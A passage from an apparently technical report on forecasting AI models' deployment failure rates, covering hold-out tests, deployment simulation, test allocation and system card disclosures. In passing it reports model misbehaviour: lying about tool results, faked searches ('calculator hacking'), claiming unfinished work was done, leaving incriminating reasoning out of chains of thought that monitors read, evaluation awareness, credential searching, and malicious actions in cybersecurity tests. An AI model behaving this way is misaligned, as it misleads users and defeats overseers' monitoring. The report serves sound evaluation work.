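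An amplified copy would not help with region D either, because the test software would also stop its sessions after 32 steps. Even if new software allowed longer sessions, the developer would need realistic user replies throughout each one. Angell and colleagues suggest simulating the user, but they tested only single exchanges. The weights also become harder to control in longer sessions, because each weight is a product of probability ratios over every token in the session, so small mismatches multiply.

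## Checking predicted rates against held-out inputs and real deployment

A developer can't check a predicted failure rate for region D (sessions of about 128 steps) without running such sessions. But they can check the prediction method by using it on a tested region without that region's results, then comparing the prediction with those results. After release, they can compare the predicted rates with the failure rates in real use.

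### Withholding a tested region

The check before release has three steps:

1. Set aside all the tests from one region.
2. Fit the outcome model to the remaining tests and predict the failure rate in the withheld region.
3. Compare the prediction with the results that were set aside.

In the running example, the best sessions to withhold are the 32-step ones. They are the longest that the developer tested, so predicting them means extrapolating towards longer sessions, as for region D. The other 900 tests in region B had three failures, one at 8 steps and two at 16. Refitting the three outcome models to those 900 tests gives these predictions:

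| Outcome model | Predicted rate at 32 steps | Predicted failures in 100 tests | Probability of exactly two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat rate | 0.33% | 0.3 | 4% |
| Constant risk per step | 1.0% | 1.0 | 18% |
| Logistic in log length | 2.6% | 2.6 | 25% |

Two of the 100 withheld tests failed. That counts against the flat rate but barely separates the other two models, whose predictions for region D differ by a factor of four. Running 1,000 tests at 32 steps would separate them much better, because the two models predict about 10 and 26 failures.

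Withholding the 16-step sessions instead would make the test too easy. The developer would have data from both shorter and longer sessions, and all three models would predict a rate between 0.4% and 0.6%, close to the observed 0.67%.

A random hold-out is even easier to pass. Suppose the developer withholds a random fifth of region B's tests. These 200 tests have about the same mix of lengths as the other 800, so any model that gets the average right for the 800 will get it right for the 200. All three outcome models predict about one failure and pass. Random hold-outs also tend to put near-copies of the same prompt on both sides of the split, as with the reworded requests in the study by Angell and colleagues. They show how well a model predicts failures on more of the same inputs, but the developer needs to know how well it predicts failures in region D.

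Even a perfect prediction for the 32-step sessions would check the extrapolation over only one doubling of length, and region D is two doublings beyond the longest test. Inputs held out from region B could not reveal a jump in the failure rate between the longest test and region D, such as the one in the earlier example of a product that summarises after 64 steps.

A developer with many tested regions can withhold each in turn, predict its failure rate from the others, and use the errors to widen the interval. Suppose the worst of ten predictions was too low by a factor of three. Applying that factor to the constant-risk prediction of 4.9% gives about 15% for region D and an overall rate of about 0.75%. If region D were a random draw from the same population as the ten withheld regions, its error would have only a 1 in 11 chance of being the largest. But region D is untested because long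 sessions are hard to run, so it probably differs from the tested regions more than a random draw would.

### Errors on unseen datasets and categories

Research on language models confirms that random hold-outs are too easy. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) studies classifiers that detect malicious prompts. It trains a classifier on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. This method is standard in research on generalisation but had not been common for this task.

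*Latent Undertow* (2026) used the same procedure on 29 datasets with probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. On familiar datasets, the probes ranked a malicious prompt above a harmless one 99.8% of the time. On withheld datasets, the best type of probe averaged 91.8% across the seven that contained both kinds of prompt, so the share of wrongly ranked pairs was about 40 times as high. The paper attributes the drop to the probes having learned a mixture of malicious intent and the surface features of particular datasets.

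Those studies classify prompts. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) is closer to predicting failures. It estimated a model's performance on unseen datasets by using a second model trained to predict the first model's errors in one domain. It also found that measures of drift, or how far a dataset is from the training data, did not consistently identify the hardest unseen datasets. This is a problem for any method that widens the uncertainty in proportion to distance.

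Some studies report small errors because they hold out something other than a kind of input. *Operadic consistency* (2026) predicted twelve language models' accuracy on four datasets from a score for how consistent each model's answers were. It predicted each model's accuracy from a line fitted to the other eleven, with an average error of 3.0 percentage points. But each test used a new model on the same datasets, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would predict accuracy on a new kind of input. An average error of 3 points would also be too large to be useful for rare failures, since regions A, B and C together contribute only 0.31 points.

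*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, October 2026) shows how the type of hold-out can change a safety decision. Safety routers choose which of several models should answer each request, and researchers usually compare them with the single safest model. But the safest model on the test data is known only with hindsight. Bhatti and Vaddina measured how much more harm results from choosing the model on the training data instead, as a real developer must. They used 393 harmful requests from the HELM Safety benchmark and pools of 2 to 44 models.

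| Pool of models | Extra harm, random split | Extra harm, whole categories withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| 44 | 3.0 points | 11.3 points |

In the larger pool, the model that looked safest on the training categories gave harmful answers to 11.3% of requests in the withheld categories, even though for each set of withheld requests, at least one model gave none. A developer who had checked the choice with a random split would have expected a much smaller gap between the chosen model and the best one.

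With two models, the effect ranged from 1.3 to 11.8 points depending on which categories were withheld. Of seven other safety datasets chosen by rules fixed in advance, only three met the study's registered test for a difference. The study is also about choosing models, not forecasting failure rates. It still supports withholding whole categories, because results on some kinds of harm poorly predicted results on others.

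### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Held-out tests are still tests. The fullest comparison of forecasts with real use is the June 2026 study by Williams and colleagues, who call their method deployment simulation:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and fix a grading prompt for every kind to be tracked.
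4. Use the share of responses that the grader flags as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to the new model's real responses and compare.

This makes the test distribution Q almost equal to the deployment distribution P, so importance weights are unnecessary. The unit is one response, not a whole session.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. More than half came from the weeks after GPT-5.4's release, and they used these to check the forecasts. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or extremism, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as lying about a tool's results.

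Two simpler methods served as baselines for the forecasts. The "Challenging Prompts" baseline used OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, and converted the results into real-world rates using the records of past models. The other baseline assumed each rate would match the previous model's. *SimVerity* (2026), which studies whether agents that succeed in simulation also succeed on physical devices, includes a similarly simple baseline that assumes the simulator's verdict is correct. Without such comparisons, it is hard to tell whether a forecast improves on a simpler method.

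Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026. After the model came out, they improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Across three releases, there were 27 cases in which both simulation and Challenging Prompts could predict whether a category of disallowed content would become more or less common. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

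In the 13 cases with larger changes, the two methods differed in five, and simulation was right in all five. Three of the five concerned extremism, where the Challenging Prompts had produced no failures from any model and so predicted no change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot, so the overall totals are a better guide to what to expect: 20 of 27 for simulation and 16 of 27 for Challenging Prompts.

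The forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, over 60 combinations of category and release. A forecast can achieve a high correlation just by reflecting which categories are common, because the most common category is over 100 times as frequent as the rarest. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

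The main registered hypothesis was that simulation would beat the assumption of no change, and the data did not support it. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the outcome. If the grader flagged K of N responses, the loss is:

loss = −[K × log(p) + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

Simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66). The table shows rates per 100,000 responses for some of these categories.

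| Category | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.2's real rate | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198 | 65 | 207 |
| Hate | 25 | 18 | 39 |
| Sexual content | 92 | 89 | 110 |
| Fabricated facts | 127 | 268 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11 | 35 |
| Sum of all 20 categories | 1,222 | 1,206 | 1,444 |

Simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become three times as common, whereas assuming no change gave no warning of the increase. Simulation did much worse on fabricated facts. Its average loss was higher overall, but would have been lower than that of the no-change assumption if fabricated facts were excluded. Excluding lying about tools instead would have widened the gap against simulation. The test is therefore weak evidence that the two methods are equally good, but it gives a developer no reason to claim that simulation is better overall.

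Williams and colleagues also report that simulation had a smaller error than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours simulation because it leaves out the categories where assuming no change worked well, but it is still relevant because developers mostly need a warning when rates change. Simulation also did better than the Challenging Prompts baseline in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers corrected an error in that baseline after seeing the outcomes and say the result should not count as confirmatory.

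The last row of the table is the closest to a deployment-wide failure rate. If we count every flagged response as a failure, and ignore responses flagged in more than one category, simulation forecast a rate of 1.22%, which was 15% below the real rate of 1.44%. Assuming no change would have given 1.21%. Because errors in different categories can partly cancel, as they did here, a total that is nearly right can hide a serious error in the forecast for one kind of harm.

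### Errors from the test environment

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast from simulation was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find out why forecasts went wrong, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after release, replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This separates two sources of error:

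forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate in second simulation) × (rate in second simulation / real rate)

The first ratio compares two simulations that differ only in whether they use GPT-5.2's or GPT-5.4's conversations, so it measures the error from a shift in inputs. The second ratio compares the same model on the same kind of conversations in simulation and in real deployment, so it measures the error from an unrealistic test environment. The two errors can be in opposite directions and partly cancel.

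The environment was the main source of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so for calculator hacking the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a mismatch between their software for generating responses and the software used in production. They say they have since fixed this mismatch.

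Matching the inputs is therefore not enough. The simulation had nearly the right P(x) but, for some categories, a badly wrong r(x), which is a failure of exchangeability and not of positivity. Suppose our developer builds software for 128-step sessions, replays realistic ones and finds a failure rate of 1% in region D, which makes the overall rate appear to be 0.34%. If the software made failures 21 times too rare, the true rate in region D would be 21% and the true overall rate would be 0.94%, even though every region in the table now had a measured rate.

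The problem is worse for agents, because their tools depend on files, websites and accounts that change. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding sessions. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

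They then asked a model to tell real continuations from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time at first and 49.5% with all the additions, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is promising for regions like D, but the evidence is indirect, because a simulation can look real and still produce the wrong failure rate. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own coding sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. But the sessions came from the subset for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code, and the original session helps less when the new model takes a different path.

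*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer-service agents in simulation. Most of the engineering work went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems, and tools that would change an account returned invented responses. The tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. But each batch had only 100 conversations, so even a batch with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of 3%. The paper presents the method as a development aid, not an exact copy of production.

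OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) suggests that the environment has improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. That figure covers only disallowed content and measures the error from the environment, not the error of a forecast for a new model. OpenAI also began comparing the new model's simulated rates with the old model's simulated rates, so that shared errors cancel out. This gives a better estimate of the change, provided that the environment distorts both models' behaviour equally.

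According to the same document, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. A developer who wants to check forecasts later has to keep a working copy of the grading procedure that produced them.

### How much the inputs shifted

The error from shifts in inputs was small partly because the conversations came from a closely related model a few months earlier. Williams and colleagues warn, in both the original and July versions of the paper, that their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do.

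They also found that the rates for a single model varied from week to week. For the typical category, rates varied more between weeks than from one model to the next, but for the categories that varied most, the change of model mattered more. Updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives, may explain part of the weekly variation. The finding suggests using the most recent conversations available, although a longer period protects better against seasonal effects.

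Outside auditors can't use recent conversations, because those are private. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication. Those conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT ran on much older models. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

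An error of either size is tolerable for some decisions. If the estimate for regions A, B and C were off by a factor of 1.75 in either direction, they would contribute between 0.18 and 0.54 percentage points to the overall failure rate. With a factor of 2.44, they would contribute between 0.13 and 0.76. Both ranges are below a release limit of 1%, but they leave out region D. The two factors are also average errors, so the actual error could be larger.

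Sheahan and Carroll looked at WildChat in more detail in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), using five OpenAI models. They found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For six categories involving tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished unfinished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, so they have little in common with agents' work. An auditor could use WildChat for something like region A, but not for region D.

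Outside auditors also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. When it was left out, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Sheahan and Carroll measured the WildChat rates with all of OpenAI's production safeguards in place, which an auditor may not be able to reproduce. WildChat also may not work as well for other companies' models, since it consists of conversations with ChatGPT.

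### Traffic and failures that the replays leave out

In the main study, Williams and colleagues excluded the coding product Codex, employees, temporary chats, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, besides the attachments, enterprise accounts and API traffic mentioned earlier. They excluded this traffic from both the forecasts and the outcomes, so the reported accuracy doesn't measure how far off the forecasts would be for it.

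Some of these exclusions could matter a lot. People may choose temporary chats for sensitive subjects, and companies that use the API write their own instructions and connect their own tools. The study doesn't report what share of use was excluded. If it were 30%, and the model failed twice as often in the excluded traffic as in the included traffic, the earlier error formula would turn a rate of 1.44% in the included traffic into 1.87% overall. Better software could bring in the attachments, but replaying more of the same conversations would never cover the users who opted out.

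Another limit is that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, and they cite the forecasts by Jones and colleagues as related work.

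The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a higher threshold. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that no new kind would occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 responses, and their search of the real traffic found none. This conclusion assumes that the search never misses a kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. There is little evidence for that assumption. In retrospect, the search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that was the only new kind in the period and was fairly common.

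Replaying more old conversations cannot cover a new model's new abilities, because those conversations contain only what people asked of the old model. If the old model stopped after 32 steps and the new one can continue for 128, none of the old conversations will belong to region D. The method also regenerates only one response at a time, so everything before that response comes from the old model's session. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments. But in a 128-step session, a new model's early mistakes could lead to later ones, and a replay that starts from the old model's first 100 steps would not include those mistakes.

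A change in the new model can also make the grading less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than the previous model. The graders judged misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, and the system card reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information there. Other tests in the card also suggest that Astra is better behaved, so much of the drop may be real, but an evaluator can't tell from the flags how much. OpenAI adds that the simulation is more useful for judging risk inside the company than for measuring safety outside it, because employees and customers use the model differently.

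## Deciding what to test next and what to report

If the developer can still run tests, building the missing test software and running some long sessions is a better option for region D (sessions of about 128 steps) than any model or bound. Suppose the developer runs 299 of these sessions and none fails. By the zero-failure formula given earlier, D's failure rate is then below about 1% with 95% confidence. D can then add at most 0.03 percentage points to the deployment-wide rate instead of 3, so the upper bound falls from 3.31% to about 0.34%, before allowing for sampling error in the other regions.

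Testing 299 sessions is useful even if some of them fail. If 15 fail, an exact 95% interval for D's rate runs from about 2.8% to 8.1%, which puts the overall rate between 0.39% and 0.55%. Whatever the result, after 299 sessions D adds at most about 0.35 percentage points of uncertainty to the overall rate. This still assumes that long sessions fail as often in the test software as in real use.

Region C (rarely tested languages) then becomes the largest source of uncertainty. Its one failure in 50 tests is compatible with a rate of up to about 10.6%, which would contribute 0.75 points. If the developer ran another 299 tests there and found six more failures, C could plausibly contribute at most about 0.29 points.

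### Dividing a test budget

The standard rule for dividing a fixed number of tests is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934. Each region gets tests in proportion to the product of its share of use and the standard deviation of its results. For pass/fail results with failure rate r, the standard deviation is √(r(1 − r)). If every test costs the same, this division gives the smallest standard error.

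The rule needs a failure rate for every region, including D. The table uses 5%, close to the prediction of the constant-risk model.

| Region | Share of use | Assumed rate | Standard deviation | Neyman share of tests | Actual share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary chat | 70% | 0.1% | 0.03 | 42% | 79% |
| B: tool sessions of 8 to 32 steps | 20% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 27% | 20% |
| C: rarely tested languages | 7% | 2% | 0.14 | 19% | 1% |
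| D: sessions of about 128 steps | 3% | 5% | 0.22 | 12% | 0% |

With 5,050 tests divided this way, the standard error for all of deployment would be about 0.074 points. Dividing them equally among the four regions would give 0.081, and dividing them in proportion to use would give 0.094. The developer's actual tests give 0.15 and leave out D. Most of the gain comes from having a reasonable number of tests in every region, and the exact proportions matter much less. The guess for D isn't critical either. If it were 0.5% instead of 5%, D would get 4% of the tests, and if it were 19%, D would get 20%.

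The developer can't take back the tests already spent on ordinary chat, so the practical question is where to put the next one. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give the amount by which one more test lowers the variance of the estimate. For a region that already has n tests, it is:

(share of use)² × rate × (1 − rate) / (n × (n + 1))

One more test in C lowers the variance about 1,200 times as much as one more in A. With no tests in D, the formula divides by zero, so D gets the first test. If the developer assigns the next 1,000 tests by this rule, 580 go to C, 420 go to D, and none go to A or B. The standard error for all of deployment would then be about 0.076 points, almost as low as if the developer had divided all the tests well from the start.

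Long sessions also cost more to run. When costs differ, the rule divides each region's allocation by the square root of its cost per test. Suppose a session in D costs 16 times as much as any other test. A budget that covers 1,000 ordinary tests would then pay for 232 tests in C and 48 in D. Even if all 48 sessions passed, D's failure rate could still be as high as 6%.

### When early results mislead the allocation

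If nobody has a good guess for the failure rates, the developer can run a small pilot in each region and use the results to divide the rest of the budget. *Position* (2025) proposes this for repeated runs of individual benchmark questions. But if a region's pilot has no failures, its estimated standard deviation is zero and the rule assigns it no further tests. If D's true failure rate were 5%, a pilot of ten sessions would still have no failures 60% of the time.

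To prevent this, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) adds half a failure to the pilot's failure count and one to its number of sessions. Ten clean sessions then give an estimated failure rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%. But ten clean sessions in ordinary chat would give the same estimate, so if all four pilots were clean, the rule would divide the remaining tests in proportion to use and send only 3% of them to D. When failures are this rare, a pilot of ten provides almost no information about which regions need more tests.

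Morikawa and colleagues simulated several ways of allocating tests among five groups of inputs with error rates from 2% to 35%. A rule that relied on early results, always sampling the group with the largest estimated gain, had a mean squared error 5 to 79 times that of the ideal allocation. Dividing the tests equally gave an error 1.4 to 1.5 times the ideal. Morikawa and colleagues propose drawing a plausible variance for each group at random before every choice, so that a group with few tests still has a chance of selection. The error with this method stayed within about 15% of the ideal. Regions A and B fail much less often than any group in that simulation, so their early results would probably be even less reliable.

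Another AI model can also supply the guesses. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had a weaker model answer each benchmark question ten times. They grouped the questions by how much the ten answers differed in meaning and used the weaker model's consistency to estimate how variable the stronger model's results would be. On average, this matched the precision of random sampling with 23% fewer graded answers. However, their formula adds 0.75 to every estimated standard deviation to ensure that groups that look easy still get tests. A pass/fail standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, so no group can get more than about 1.7 times as many tests as another, relative to its size. The benchmarks were exam-style questions with checkable answers, on which failures are far more common than in the running example. For a safety evaluation,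 the previous model's failures in each region may be a better guide.

### Minimum quotas and severe harms

Neyman allocation minimises the error in a single average, but a developer may have good reasons to override it. Morikawa and colleagues warn that it can assign very few tests to small or apparently stable groups that matter for safety or fairness. They recommend setting a minimum number of tests for each group and reporting how many each group received. In the running example, the minimum could be 299 tests per region. If a region had no failures in 299 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1%. Four regions would need 1,196 tests, less than a quarter of the number the developer has already run.

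*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) tested a minimum quota on benchmark tasks. It grouped 1,253 difficult tasks into 25 clusters, mainly by which of 18 AI models failed them. It then held out each model in turn, rebuilt the clusters without it, and tested how well a small sample of tasks recovered the ranking of the held-out model's weakest clusters. The table gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

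| Tasks sampled | Random | Divided by benchmark | At least 3 per cluster, the rest by cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The quota helped most when there were few tasks, and the advantage had disappeared by 100 tasks. The figures of 0.81 and 0.74 are noisy, each with a margin of more than 0.1. Testing three tasks in each of 25 clusters would also take 75 tasks, so a sample of 50 could not have met the quota in all 25.

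Saban also compared the quota with an equal division, using clusters built from all 18 models. With 25 tasks, the equal division recovered none of the ranking (0.00, against 0.95 for the quota), because one task per cluster can only give a failure rate of 0% or 100%. With 100 or more tasks, it did slightly better than the quota. A developer with few tests is therefore better off merging regions, or testing some of them properly, before spreading tests across all of them. However, the study measured how well a sample ranks a model's weaknesses, and a sample that ranks them well can still give an inaccurate failure rate.

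Severe harms can justify a further departure from the rule. If a failure in D does ten times as much damage as a failure elsewhere, the developer can multiply D's allocation by ten before dividing the budget, which raises its share of the tests from 12% to 59%. This allocation is designed to estimate the average damage per session, so the developer should still report the ordinary failure rate separately. The factor of ten also needs a justification. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those had a principled basis for their levels.

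### Gaps that tests can't fill well

Nobody can test a model with a tool that doesn't exist yet, but the developer can state which tools the reported rate covers and withdraw the rate for sessions that use a new one. Testing a model on live systems or against real attackers is also hard, for the reasons given earlier.

Skilled attack campaigns can provide strong evidence about whether a model is safe, but they don't give a deployment-wide failure rate. In Kaur's illustrative example, a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide as much evidence for a harm rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000. A campaign that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often provides no evidence, however high its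 success rate.

A limited release can supply the missing data for some of these gaps. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes an initial period of restricted use inside OpenAI, with monitors that alert staff who can stop a task. OpenAI used that experience to design the safeguards for external release, which include monitoring all external use that involves tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first and that paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. A few days may be enough to find common failures, but is too short to reveal the week-to-week variation that Williams and colleagues found.

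In the running example, suppose the developer allows long sessions for a small group of users, grades 300 of these sessions with the same grader as before, and finds three failures. The two analysts had expected failure rates of 5% and 20% in region D. After these results, both expect about 1.3%, so the overall rate is about 0.35%. If long sessions later grow from 3% to 10% of use, the overall rate rises to about 0.42%, even if the failure rate in each region stays the same. The developer therefore has to keep updating the shares of use as well.

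The developer should grade a random sample of sessions rather than rely on user reports, because users are more likely to report failures they can see. The grading procedure also has to stay fixed. If the developer improves the grader, running the old and new versions on the same sessions for a while can measure the difference.

The first users may not resemble later ones. Suppose the developer first invites experienced programmers, whose long sessions fail 1% of the time. If these programmers eventually account for a fifth of long sessions, and everyone else's long sessions fail 4% of the time, D's true rate will be 3.4%, more than three times the early estimate. This is another positivity violation, since the other users had no chance of entering the early data. Choosing the first users at random would fix much of the problem, but it would not help with people who start using the product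 only after the full release, or with attackers who wait until then.

A limited release also exposes real people to the failures it measures. At a failure rate of 5%, 300 long sessions would include about 15 failures. That may be acceptable if users can easily undo the damage, but not if each failure reveals someone's confidential data. The developer should decide in advance how many failures would end the release.

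### Choosing what to do about a gap

For each gap, the developer can work through these questions and stop at the first one that leads to an action:

1. Can the developer test the region safely and at a reasonable cost? If so, test it. This covers most practical gaps, and structural gaps that new test software would close.
2. Would the overall rate stay below the release limit even if every use in the region failed? If so, report the full range, which is the widest possible interval.
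3. Is the break-even rate well above every rate that a reasonable model predicts, with no sign of a new cause of failure? If so, extrapolate and report a wide interval.
4. Can the developer keep these uses out of the deployment? If so, restrict it until tests exist.
5. If none of these applies, decline to state a deployment-wide rate, and report the rate for the tested regions with the bounds.

The table applies the questions to four gaps, with a release limit of 1%.

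| Gap | Share of use | Break-even rate | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region C | 7% | not needed | test: a few hundred ordinary tests are enough |
| Region D | 3% | 23%, or 9% after sampling error | restrict sessions to 32 steps, build the software, then test |
| Sessions of 40 steps, if D consisted of these | 3% | 23%, or 9% after sampling error | extrapolate: the three models predict 0.5% to 3% |
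| Attackers who adapt | unknown | can't be calculated | decline to state a rate that includes them |

Region D fails the third question because the logistic model predicts a failure rate of 19%, above the lower break-even figure. "Well above" is a matter of judgment, and a developer under pressure to release has an incentive to interpret it generously, so an outside auditor could reasonably ask the developer to specify the margin in advance. Declining to state a rate prevents the developer from supporting the release with a number that the tests can't justify, but it doesn't settle whether to release the model.

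### A model report

Before running any new tests, the developer in the example could publish the two tables below. The first describes the coverage.

| Region | Share of expected use | Tests | Failures | 95% interval for the failure rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary chat | 70% | 4,000 | 4 | 0.03% to 0.26% | well covered |
| B: tool sessions of 8 to 32 steps | 20% | 1,000 | 5 | 0.16% to 1.2% | well covered |
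| C: rarely tested languages | 7% | 50 | 1 | 0.05% to 10.6% | thinly covered |
| D: sessions of about 128 steps | 3% | 0 | none observed | 0% to 100% | uncovered |

The second gives the estimates and what they depend on.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Estimand | the share of all sessions, in the expected mix of use, that end in failure under the fixed grading procedure |
| Trimmed rate | 0.32% for regions A, B and C, which make up 97% of use (90% interval: 0.19% to 0.75%) |
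| Extrapolated rate | 0.46% for all use, if each step in a long session is as risky as in a shorter one; 0.33% and 0.89% under the two other models |
| Bounds for all use | 0.31% to 3.31%, or 0.18% to 3.73% with sampling error |
| Break-even for a 1% limit | 23% of sessions in D would have to fail, or 9% after allowing for sampling error |
| Main untested assumption | sessions fail as often in real use as in tests with the same recorded features |
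| Action | sessions stop at 32 steps until the developer has tested longer ones |

A reader who expects 10% of long sessions to fail can use these tables to add 0.3 points to the 0.31 points from the tested regions and estimate a deployment-wide failure rate of 0.61%.

### What system cards disclose

When AI companies release a model, they describe its tests and safeguards in a system card. The closest match to this report is the simulation of internal coding tasks in the GPT-6 Astra card. OpenAI reports that 34 of 54,218 tasks (0.063%) received a flag at severity 3 or higher, compared with 73 (0.135%) for the previous model. A reader can use these counts to calculate a 95% interval of about 0.04% to 0.09% for Astra.

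The card defines severity 3 as misaligned behaviour that users would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Another 13.62% of tasks received a flag at severity 1 or 2, so counting every flag as a failure would make the rate more than 200 times as high. The card also reports that flags for searching for credentials became more common while the total fell, which a single overall rate would not show.

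According to the card, tasks were included only if they had at least one tool call and a recoverable conversation and workspace. The card doesn't give the share of internal coding work that met these conditions, so readers can't calculate bounds for the rest. It also doesn't estimate how much the results would differ for external use.

The card also provides evidence on whether the tests resemble real use. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Among tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than its predecessor. In a separate test with planted security weaknesses, Astra attempted no attacks, but according to the card, this does not establish how it would behave in other settings.

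External tests described in the same card show why a report needs to state the test conditions. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity tasks with apparent internet access. Astra carried out malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly prohibited using it. A deployment-wide rate for this behaviour would depend heavily on how often users state such limits, so the wording of the instructions should be one of the features that define the regions.

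OpenAI's preview card for GPT-5.6 shows performance as a curve across levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score, and OpenAI says it plans to update the card at general release. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, up from "very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. That explanation is useful, but a reader can't combine a rating like "low" with shares of use or compare it with a break-even rate.

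Benchmarks also often omit what they leave untested. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 they reviewed (34%) specified the risks they did not cover. Williams and colleagues suggest that system cards also include forecasts of failure rates and, after release, a comparison of those forecasts with what happened. The Astra card's change log up to September 29, 2026 lists corrections, clarifications and new appendices, but no such comparison.
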